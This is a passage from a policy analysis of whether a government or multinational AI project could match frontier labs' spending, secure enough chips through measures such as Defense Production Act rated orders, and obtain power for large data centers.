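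Forecasts for 2027 range from $1 trillion to $1.66 trillion, largely because analysts count different companies. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four firms alone. The rating agency Moody's expects more than $1 trillion from those four plus Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* that S&P, which replaces CoreWeave with SpaceX, now the owner of xAI, forecasts more than $1.3 trillion. The market researcher TrendForce adds four Chinese companies and forecasts over $1.5 trillion, 60 percent more than in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Morgan Stanley, which includes specialized data-center operators, has the highest forecast, at $1.66 trillion. ARIVA.de's *2 Konzerne zahlen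 über 40 Prozent* (2026) notes that even this estimate excludes rented facilities.

### What a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program would cost now

People who want governments to build AI often point to the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which put astronauts on the Moon. In July 2025, Berg and Ho converted the peak annual spending into modern money. The Manhattan Project spent about 0.4 percent of US GDP in its peak year, equivalent to $122 billion. NASA spent about 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo, or $244 billion.

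A budget the size of Apollo's would therefore be about a third of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, and one the size of the Manhattan Project's would be about a sixth. Amazon's capital spending alone is close to the Apollo figure.

In 2024, the American government could still have matched the four companies with an Apollo-sized effort, since by Fitzgerald's figures they spent about $250 billion that year. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* also shows their spending roughly tripling in two years. MacAskill warned that a public project must start before the sums become too large, and they are already too large for a government to match the industry's total.

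Berg and Ho concluded that an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year could speed up AI development considerably. But they assumed that the government would also consolidate the private sector's computing power. They estimated that American companies would spend about the same amount on AI hardware anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing on trend. In their scenario, public money replaces private purchases. A project that left the companies alone would have to raise the same sum and compete with companies that were still buying their own hardware.

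A coalition would have a larger tax base. The table applies the two historical shares to several possible memberships, using round figures for 2025 GDP. The last column compares the Apollo-sized budget with $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' forecast.

| Coalition | Combined GDP | 0.4 percent | 0.8 percent | Apollo-sized budget as a share of the four firms' capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
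| United States alone | $30.5 trillion | $122 billion | $244 billion | 33% |
| MacAskill's nine founding countries | $51 trillion | $204 billion | $408 billion | 56% |
| The same countries without the United States | $20.5 trillion | $82 billion | $164 billion | 22% |
| EU and European Economic Area, United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada | $28 trillion | $112 billion | $224 billion | 31% |

Even the nine founders, spending at the Apollo rate, would have little more than half of what four companies spend. They would also share the burden unevenly. MacAskill wants the United States to provide 52 percent of the capital, although it has about 60 percent of the group's GDP. The United States would pay $212 billion of the $408 billion, or 0.7 percent of its GDP. The other eight would pay $196 billion, or nearly 1 percent of theirs.

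### What one lab spends on research

A public project would not need to match the industry's capital spending, because most of that money has little to do with training frontier models. In the third quarter, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in capital spending went to its cloud business, which rents computers to companies of every kind. Meta uses AI to rank posts and target advertisements. A large share of the industry's AI chips run inference, and a public project could train a frontier model without doing that work.

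A public project would have to match the research and training budget of one leading lab. OpenAI's was $19.2 billion in 2025, up from $7.8 billion in 2024. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) takes these figures from audited accounts, which Zitron says the Financial Times verified independently. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives the same $34 billion total for OpenAI's spending, citing the Financial Times. More than half of the research and training budget, $10.6 billion, went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes that payment was mostly for training models.

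OpenAI has not published a figure for 2026, but it is possible to make a rough estimate. Reuters, in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), relays a report that the company will spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, and that it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and total spending of about $80 billion. Research and development made up 56 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2025. If the share is the same this year,

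0.56 × ($35 billion + $45 billion) ≈ $45 billion.

Extending the 2025 growth rate for another year gives a similar figure, $47 billion. Both methods are imprecise, because the first mixes cash spending with accounting costs, which include shares given to employees, and the second assumes that a young company's budget will multiply by 2.5 two years in a row.

Anthropic's budget is smaller. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least $5.9 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, and at most 27 percent went to serving customers.

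Anthropic's spending then rose sharply. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions "an additional $5 billion" in computing costs in the third quarter. This appears to be an increase over the second quarter rather than a total, because only an increase fits the report's statement that Anthropic earned less revenue per dollar of computing than before. The second quarter's computing bill was about $5.5 billion, so the third quarter's would have been about $10.5 billion. If two thirds again went to research, and the fourth quarter is no cheaper, Anthropic will spend about $20 billion on research computing in 2026, not counting salaries.

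OpenAI's and Anthropic's research budgets add up to about $65 billion, or 9 percent of the four companies' capex. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since capex buys equipment that lasts for years and the labs mostly pay for computing as they use it. But a public project looks far more affordable when compared with a single lab than with the four companies.

| Annual budget | Cost | Share of the nine founders' GDP | Share without the United States |
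|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing, 2026 estimate | $20 billion | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2026 estimate | $45 billion | 0.09% | 0.22% |
| Three times OpenAI's | $135 billion | 0.26% | 0.66% |
| Ten times OpenAI's | $450 billion | 0.88% | 2.2% |

The nine founders could match OpenAI's budget with less than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Without the United States, the other eight would need about half the Manhattan Project's share. They could pay for three times OpenAI's budget and still spend a smaller share of GDP than Apollo did. Ten times OpenAI's budget would exceed Apollo's share for either group.

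MacAskill asks only for training runs three or ten times larger. A lab's research budget also pays for staff and smaller experiments, which a project would not have to increase by the same factor, so the last two rows are probably too high. Existing public plans still fall well short of private spending. The yearly budget in Juijn and colleagues' "CERN for AI" plan is about a quarter of the estimate for OpenAI.

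Other factors make the real cost higher. OpenAI and Anthropic recover part of their spending from customers, whereas taxpayers would bear the whole cost of a project that sold nothing. The labs also rent most of their computing power. Anthropic, for instance, will pay the chip company Broadcom about $161 billion for equipment on five-year leases. A government that bought such equipment outright would pay for most of it in the first year or two, if it could get the chips at all.

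The third difficulty is that lab budgets keep rising. OpenAI reportedly expects to earn $105 billion in 2027 and burn another $40 billion, which would bring its spending to about $145 billion. If research stayed at 56 percent of spending, it would cost $82 billion. Governments that approved a budget in 2026 to match OpenAI's research spending would have about half of what they needed a year later, and tripling OpenAI's research budget would cost as much as the Apollo program. The research share may well fall as OpenAI gains customers, which would make the increase smaller.

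The companies also have large long-term spending plans. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI expects to spend $856 billion on computing between 2026 and 2030, an average of $171 billion a year, for both research and customers. Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion, running to 2036. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. If two thirds of that went to research, Anthropic alone would spend about $69 billion a year on research computing, more than three times its estimated spending for 2026.

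Some labs also belong to much larger companies, so they have no single budget for a government to match. Google DeepMind can draw on Alphabet's data centers. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centers in 2027, more than the whole Apollo-sized budget. But xAI won't have all of that computing power to itself, because SpaceX has agreed to rent capacity worth up to $120.5 billion to Anthropic.

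### How reliable public money would be

The Manhattan and Apollo figures are for peak years. NASA's spending peaked in 1966 and was falling when astronauts first landed on the Moon in 1969. The government then canceled the last planned landings. A project competing with private labs would need more money for each new model, so its budget could not shrink after a few years.

The American government is poorly placed to promise long-term spending. Congress approves most discretionary spending one year at a time, and federal agencies generally may not commit money that Congress has yet to approve. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. A public project could sign a contract like that only if Congress gave it the money, or special authority, in advance.

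Governments can also abandon large projects partway through, as the United States did with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas designed to be far more powerful than anything at CERN. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, and most of the foreign contributions its planners had counted on never came. Congress canceled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and workers had dug more than 20 kilometers of tunnel.

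CERN had steadier funding because its member states pay yearly contributions under a treaty, with each country's share based on its national income. It completed its own large collider in 2008. A public joint project with a similar treaty would be harder to cancel than the Texas machine. But CERN costs less than $2 billion a year, and parliaments might scrutinize a budget of $50 billion or $100 billion much more closely, particularly if it had to double every year. Under MacAskill's plan, a single vote in Congress could also remove more than half of the funding.

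### How reliable private money is

Private money has also begun to look less certain. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow, the cash left from a company's business after capex, was negative at three of the four largest spenders: minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta. A year earlier, those three had a combined surplus of $36.4 billion. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over.

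According to Finance.ua, the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Alphabet, whose shares fell nearly 13 percent in one day, accounted for more than half of the loss. Chittum reports that investors were also worried about Google's search business, which grew 12 percent when analysts had expected 15, so AI spending was only part of the reason.

The companies can cover the shortfall by borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion. Moody's thinks most of the large cloud companies can take on more debt, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow their spending if income keeps lagging behind investment. By mid-2026, the five companies it follows had about $770 billion of debt and another $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly don't count as debt, including data-center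 leases that have not yet begun.

Those commitments protect much of private spending over the next few years if enthusiasm for AI fades, which makes a sudden stop less likely. Alphabet had signed contracts for $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September. Most of Anthropic's large contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, although it can leave the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice from early 2027. But the contracts protect spending only if the customers can pay, and the labs are counting on revenue they have not yet earned.

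Frontier labs have had no trouble raising money so far. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which equals a year of Manhattan Project spending under Berg and Ho's conversion. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that investors bought more shares than the company had planned to sell, at a price above its target range, even though the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 percent since early October. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to the founders. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others bought a further $26 billion of shares privately.

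Anthropic had little immediate need for the money. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that it already had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. The new shares bring the total to roughly $250 billion, which would pay for its research computing for about 12 years at the 2026 rate, or for less than four years at the rate its contracts imply. OpenAI has less financial room. It projected that its March funding would run out in 2028, and *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) has since reported that it is spending faster than it forecast.

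### If private investment fell

A fall in private investment would help a public project most by slowing the growth of its rivals' budgets. If OpenAI had to cut its research spending to half of the 2026 estimate, a public project with three times OpenAI's budget would cost $68 billion a year, or 0.13 percent of the nine founders' GDP. One with ten times the budget would cost $225 billion a year, a share of GDP close to the Manhattan Project's. Any lead would also last longer. Computing might be cheaper too, since The Information was already reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in December 2026.

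The private labs would benefit from those lower prices too, and the chips already installed would remain if new investment fell. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. A lab that could no longer raise money might rent idle computers cheaply and continue, or sell itself to a company with a profitable business elsewhere. Microsoft still has money left over after its capital spending, and Google's search business took in $63 billion in the third quarter. A crash might remove OpenAI or Anthropic as independent companies and leave Google DeepMind as the project's main rival.

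A crash could also weaken support for the public project. Tax revenue would probably fall along with share prices, and some legislators would take the crash as proof that AI had never been worth the money. Governments would gain on the labs only if they kept spending after private investors stopped, and they could rely on doing so only if they had committed several years of funding before the crash.

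## Could the project get enough chips?

The factories that make AI chips are already full, so a public project would need more than money to get chips quickly. The United States has a law that could put the project ahead of private customers, while other governments have weaker or less direct powers. But chip output in 2027 is close to fixed, so most of the chips the project gained would be chips that other buyers had expected to receive.

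### Where the shortages are

An AI accelerator passes through several companies before it reaches a data center. Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon designs it. TSMC prints the processor's circuits on silicon wafers using its most advanced processes, called 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips fast enough to keep the processor supplied with data. TSMC or a contractor then joins the processor and the memory in one unit, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's method is called CoWoS.

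Design is the only step in chip production without a physical limit on output. A government could commission its own chip, but it would probably wait two or three years for the design and then need the same factories as everyone else.

Those factories are short of both wafer and packaging capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, September 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple hold most of TSMC's advanced capacity. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027 and another 175,000 in 2028, according to *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That is two to three times the usual yearly expansion, but the bank still sees the gap between supply and demand widening.

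In July, TSMC's chief executive called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC can package about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims to reach 227,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Chen gave a slightly lower figure for 2027 and reported that new packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive (2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*).

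Doubling capacity will not end the shortage. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's packaging lines to be full in 2027 and some server processor work to go to the contractors ASE and Amkor, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Testing is also taking longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long.

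Only three companies make HBM in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025 they had sold all their 2026 output, and Micron expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026.

| Step | Main suppliers | Supply in late 2026 | Time needed to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | No physical limit | Two to three years for a new design |
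| Advanced wafers | TSMC | Short, with the gap expected to continue | About two years to upgrade a factory, four to five to build one |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Full, and expected to stay full in 2027 | At least seven to nine months for equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2026 output sold in advance | Roughly two years or more for a new factory |

The wafer estimates come from Epoch AI, which says the equipment for an upgrade, mostly from ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. A government that placed a large order today could therefore affect TSMC's packaging output in late 2027 but could do little about the wafer supply before 2029.

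### How private buyers hold their place

Private companies secured their place in the queue by committing early. A lab or hyperscaler promises to buy chips or computing for several years, as Anthropic has done with Broadcom. Relying on such promises, the chip designer reserves wafers, packaging and memory, often paying part of the price in advance. Nvidia had about $50 billion of supply commitments in October 2025, and its annual reports list billions of dollars in prepaid supply and capacity agreements.

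A newcomer can buy from the designer's share of TSMC's capacity or ask TSMC for capacity of its own, and neither is cheap. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is considering raising packaging prices by as much as 20 percent, and that customers who want more than their original allocation could see some costs rise by up to 25 percent. Amazon recently won a larger share of 3-nanometer capacity, Chen reports, but did so by bringing more of its own chip designs to production.

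Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is also putting timely delivery ahead of cost. It placed this year's equipment orders at existing prices instead of bargaining for discounts. A government willing to overpay would be bidding against companies that already overpay.

### Buying early

Belfield suggests that governments buy the next generation of chips before it reaches the market, which is the least coercive way to get them. A government is an attractive customer to suppliers if its commitment is binding, but TSMC will not build a factory for a buyer whose budget may disappear after the next election.

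The American government is considering a purchase large enough to test whether a public project could get enough chips. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Juijn and colleagues' budget comes to about €61,000 per chip, including buildings and networking. At that price, $46 billion would buy around 700,000 chips, less than 3 percent of the 26 million high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship in 2027.

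Congress has not provided the money. The request depends on a separate $350 billion spending bill, and Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported in early December that the bill appeared to have reached a dead end. The government is running on a temporary budget that, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, prevents agencies from starting projects that had no funding in 2026. It also blocks some new multiyear purchases by the military. Nvidia's private customers can still sign contracts while the temporary budget is in effect.

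### Rated orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the American government a stronger tool, the rated order, which a supplier must fill before any unrated order. Rated orders have two priority levels, DO and DX, and suppliers must fill DX orders first. The military places hundreds of thousands of DO orders a year, mostly for routine supplies. The Defense Department keeps DX for a short list of programs such as missile defense and nuclear-armed submarines.

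Suppose Nvidia expects 500,000 chips in March and has promised all of them to private customers. The government places a DO order for 100,000, due the same month. Nvidia generally has to accept the order because it normally sells such chips. It may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. It delivers the 100,000 and delays some private orders. If a DX order for another 50,000 arrives and Nvidia doesn't have enough chips left to fill both government orders, it fills the DX order first.

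Nvidia also has to pass the rating on to American suppliers whose parts it needs for the order. Customers who have to wait cannot sue Nvidia for damages caused by its compliance. That protection does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) extends it only from September 30 to December 11, 2026, when the temporary budget also runs out. Congress usually renews the act, but Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. A pending bill would extend it by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

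A project would have to qualify as national defense. It probably would, since the legal definition covers energy, critical infrastructure and some assistance to foreign countries. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition to support favored industries.

The law makes it harder for the government to control a whole market than to place an order. Under the current act, the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs in any less disruptive way. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit such control to one year, which could be extended by 180 days. A project that took a modest share of Nvidia's chips could probably rely on ordinary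 rated orders. If it took nearly all of them for several years, the companies would have a good argument that it was controlling the market.

The act also doesn't let the government take chips that companies already own. Berg and Ho write that the act lets the government requisition resources for generating energy, but Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that Congress let the original requisition power expire in 1953. OpenAI would keep its existing computing power unless it agreed to share it or Congress passed another law.

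### Countries that American orders do not reach

The Defense Production Act does not cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan, SK Hynix's in South Korea or ASML's in the Netherlands. The US government therefore cannot order TSMC to make more chips for Nvidia, but because Nvidia is in California, it can require Nvidia to sell the project the chips it receives. It could do the same with AMD. TSMC also makes advanced wafers in Arizona, though for now it sends many of them to Taiwan for packaging.

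The United States would need Taiwan's help to increase Nvidia's share of TSMC's output. During the shortage of car chips in early 2021, the American, German and Japanese governments asked Taiwan to favor their carmakers. TSMC agreed to favor the carmakers if it could increase its capacity, but it did not promise to delay other customers' orders.

Each of these countries can also withhold goods:

- Taiwan licenses exports of advanced technology. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa during a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days.
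- South Korea can direct the supply of scarce goods in an emergency, as it did with face masks in 2020.
- Japan tightened licensing of chipmaking chemicals for South Korea in 2019.
- In September 2025 the Netherlands used a law from 1952 to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker.

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have agreements with the Pentagon under which their firms can volunteer to prioritize American defense orders. Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories, has no such agreement. MacAskill's nine founding countries include the first three but not Taiwan, while Belfield's coalition does include Taiwan.

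A European project without the United States would be in a much weaker position. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows the European Commission to impose priority orders during a declared crisis, but only on certain factories in the EU, none of which makes leading AI accelerators. The project would have to queue as an ordinary customer of Nvidia or AMD, and an American rated order could delay its chips.

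The US government could free chips for the project by refusing more export licenses, but this would help less than rated orders because OpenAI and Anthropic could buy those chips too. The government controls where companies may ship advanced chips, including many made abroad with American technology. Since January 2026, firms that want to sell Nvidia's H200 to China have had to certify that there is enough supply for American buyers.

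### Two projects that had priority

The Manhattan Project's first priority rating left it behind other military programs competing for the same materials. Within days of taking over the project in September 1942, the army engineer Leslie Groves obtained authority to use the AAA rating, the highest available during the Second World War.

Groves used the AAA priority rating sparingly, mainly when a missing part threatened to delay work, because officials feared that wider use would disrupt other war production. Most of the Manhattan Project ran on somewhat lower ratings. It couldn't get enough copper under any rating for the giant magnets that separated uranium, so it borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. An AI project short of advanced chips could substitute older ones, but it would need more of them and more electricity.

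Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop COVID-19 vaccines, is a closer parallel, because private companies with other customers did most of the work. In 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act 18 times to help vaccine makers get equipment, ingredients and factory time. Those orders helped produce vaccines quickly, but some of the suppliers' other customers had to wait.

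One was Horizon Therapeutics, which sold Tepezza, a drug for an eye disease that can damage sight. Its contractor, Catalent, had to give production slots to COVID-19 vaccines. Horizon ran short of Tepezza in December 2020, and the drug's quarterly sales fell from $344 million to about $2 million. Production resumed in the spring. Horizon survived because it was large and the interruption was short. A young AI lab that lost its chips for several months would also lose ground to rivals that had kept theirs.

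In 2021 the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that American priority orders were delaying filters and other supplies it needed for its COVID-19 vaccines. In June the United States removed the priority ratings from orders for three vaccines it was not yet using, so suppliers could decide which of those orders to fill first. The ratings had no formal effect in India, but they had still delayed an Indian competitor of the American vaccine makers.

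### How many chips a larger run would take

How badly priority orders would hurt private labs depends mainly on the size of the project. Take a training run three times larger than the biggest private one at the end of 2027. Berg and Ho put the largest known run in July 2025 at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With fivefold annual growth for two and a half years, the private run would reach

4 × 10²⁶ × 5²·⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP,

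and the public one 6.7 × 10²⁸.

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, one being the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip that many labs used in 2024. When it calculates with 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that speeds up training, an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, one H100 supplies about 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. The public run would then need

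6.7 × 10²⁸ / 6.9 × 10²¹ ≈ 9.7 million H100-equivalents.

New chips are faster than H100s. If the average accelerator shipped in 2027 equals three H100s, which is a rough guess, the project needs 3.2 million accelerators. That is 12 percent of the 26 million in DIGITIMES' forecast.

The table varies the assumptions.

| Assumption | Run 3 times larger | Run 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 100-day run, private runs grow fivefold a year | 12% of 2027 output | 41% |
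| The run lasts 200 days | 6% | 21% |
| The project needs as many chips again for experiments | 25% | 83% |
| Growth of private runs slows to 2.5-fold a year | 2% | 7% |

These shares assume that the chips are delivered over a full year. If the project wanted all 3.2 million within six months, it would take a quarter of the industry's output during that time. If it wanted them within three months, it would take half. The project would also keep the chips after the 100 days, for experiments and later models.

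A run three times larger looks possible without cutting private companies below their 2026 supply. It would take 12 percent of TSMC's expected packaging work in 2027, or about 270,000 wafers. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's needs alone to grow by 400,000 wafers, so the project could take its chips from that growth. A tenfold run would take more than growth could cover, especially if the project also needed chips for experiments.

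### Epoch AI's estimate for the United States

Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents of computing power by the end of 2027. They started with the AI hardware already in the United States, which they valued at about $99 billion based on Nvidia's sales, the American share of the world's AI computing and four years of depreciation. They then added projected American purchases averaging $230 billion a year.

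The estimate therefore mostly counts chips that private companies own or would have bought. Berg and Ho do not address how the government would persuade or force the owners to give them up. They also omit Google's own chips, which they say were about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off Nvidia's supply, that extra demand could raise prices, and that smaller test runs would take time whatever the budget. Their figure of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a 100-day run is generous. It requires each H100-equivalent to do about 60 percent more work than it would using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of full speed. At 40 percent, the run would reach 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to their headline result of 2 × 10²⁹.

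But 27 million now looks low as an estimate of supply. At three H100-equivalents each, DIGITIMES' 26 million accelerators would equal 78 million H100s. Even if American buyers received only half of them, one year's deliveries would exceed Berg and Ho's total.

### Who would go without

The Defense Production Act can change which chip orders are filled first and finance new factory capacity, but that capacity would arrive too late for a training run in 2027, and existing chip factories have none to spare. Oil refining had the same problem in October 2026, when the Trump administration used the act to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel output. The energy adviser Tom Kloza told CBS News that the move could not help quickly because "there is no slack in U.S. refining" (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act*).

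Priority therefore gives the project more chips and its rivals fewer. Suppose private training runs shrank in proportion to the chips the project took. A project run planned to be three times larger than private runs would end up 3.4 times larger, because private labs would lose 12 percent of their supply. By the formula that links the size of a run to the length of the lead, this would extend the project's lead from 8 months to 9. If the run were planned to be ten times larger, private labs would lose 41 percent of their supply, the run would end up 17 times larger, and the lead would grow from 17 months to 21.

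The actual loss to the labs could be smaller or larger. They have chips from earlier years, and they can move some of their chips from inference to training. Rated orders let the supplier decide which unrated customers wait. Nvidia might fill OpenAI's orders on time and delay those from universities, start-ups or foreign buyers. Google designs its own accelerators, so an order that took only Nvidia's chips might leave Google DeepMind mostly unaffected.

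If a public project wins by using rated orders, part of its advantage comes from limiting what the labs can buy, so it has not simply outcompeted them. The restriction is mild if the project takes 6 or 12 percent of the chip supply for one year, but taking 83 percent would come close to a ban on private frontier training.

The project could avoid most of this by paying for factories that nobody would otherwise build. JPMorgan reports that some of TSMC's customers are already considering Intel and Samsung, although it expects both to remain about one generation behind TSMC. The US government has owned roughly a tenth of Intel since August 2025 and could give the company a large, reliable order. But if the new capacity took two years to arrive and private training runs kept growing fivefold a year, those runs would be 25 times larger by then than when the government placed its order.

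## Would state control of power, land and permits give it a lead?

Arranging electricity for a data center now often takes longer than constructing the building, and governments can shorten the wait. This would give a public project a lead only if private labs did not get the same help, and they already get a lot of it.

### What holds data centers up

A developer that wants grid power applies to the local utility or grid operator. Engineers then study whether existing lines and power plants can handle the extra load. If they can't, the developer waits for upgrades. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, Electrical Contractor puts the average wait for a 100-megawatt (MW) connection at seven years. Virginia Business reports that data-center requests to the utility Dominion total about 70 gigawatts (GW), or 70,000 MW. Dominion expects to connect about 25 GW by the end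 of 2031 and has set no dates for the rest.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building a data center | 1–3 years |
| Getting a large transformer | 2–4 years |
| Building a transmission line in a rich country | 4–8 years |
| Getting a gas turbine | About 5 years |

The data-center figure comes from *Electricity 2026*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that gives a range of 5 to 15 years for new grid infrastructure in general. The range for transmission lines is an earlier IEA estimate. The transformer figure comes from Electrical Contractor, and the turbine figure comes from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's 2026 work on AI.

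Developers can avoid the grid by burning gas on site, but then they have to wait for turbines. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova, the American manufacturer, had 116 GW of turbines under contract by August, with deliveries running to 2031. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW and Mitsubishi 35 GW. According to Arkolith's *GE Vernova's 116 GW Backlog Tests AI Power Demand*, GE Vernova makes about 20 GW a year and hopes to reach 30 GW in 2030. Its backlog includes reservations as well as firm orders, so some of it may be cancelled.

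Permits add to the delay. Gas generators need air permits, and transmission lines have to cross many owners' land. American builders completed only 322 miles of high-voltage line in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). Local opposition can also stop a project at a late stage. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that in June 2026 San Marcos became the first Texas city to temporarily ban new data centers, and that in July New York's governor paused construction of the largest ones for a year. Hill County, also in Texas, adopted a ban in May but withdrew it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million.

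### Epoch AI's case for a 7.4-gigawatt site

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 MW. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects current construction to make Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin the largest site, at 2,263 MW in 2028. The data center figures cover computing hardware but not its cooling.

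Berg and Ho argued in July 2025 that an American national project could power a single 7.4 GW site by the end of 2027, enough to run their 27 million H100-equivalents. They pointed to 8.8 GW of gas-fired plants that developers already planned to finish in 2027. New plants for the site would cost about $8 billion, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have suppliers fill its orders first. They concluded that chips would limit the project before power did.

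But 7.4 GW looks much too low for that many chips. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip, and Berg and Ho add 10 percent for cooling and other overheads:

27 million × 1,275 watts × 1.1 ≈ 38 GW.

Newer chips do more work per watt. Berg and Ho assume an improvement of 40 percent a year, which would roughly halve the total. The rest of the reduction apparently comes from multiplying by 0.4, their assumption for utilization. Utilization normally means the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves, and a chip working at 40 percent of its top speed still draws most of its full power. Without that factor, the site would need

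7.4 / 0.4 = 18.5 GW.

Estimates for actual sites support the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 860 watts each. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have newer chips, and its projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents should need about 440 watts each. At those rates, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 12 to 23 GW before cooling, well above the 8.8 GW of planned gas plants.

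The schedule can also no longer be met, because the United States has not started a national project and only about a year remains until the end of 2027. The government could use a rated order to claim turbines from GE Vernova, but 18.5 GW would take about 11 months of the company's output. A large gas plant then usually takes two years or more to build, so the project would have to take over plants that others are already finishing. The biggest private sites that Epoch AI expects around the end of 2027 would hold about a seventh of the 27 million.

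A training run three times larger than the biggest private one would need about 9.7 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. These chips would draw 4.3 to 8.3 GW, two to four times as much as the largest planned site. Training for 200 days instead would halve the power draw. The project could also train one model across several sites, as Microsoft intends to do with Fairwater and a sister site in Atlanta. MacAskill's plan would probably require this, because it puts half of the data centers outside the United States.

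### Which advantages a state could keep for itself

In his Forethought note, MacAskill says governments could get around energy bottlenecks by commissioning power plants, waiving environmental restrictions or redirecting existing supply, and could also ease zoning rules. Private developers already benefit from some version of most of these measures.

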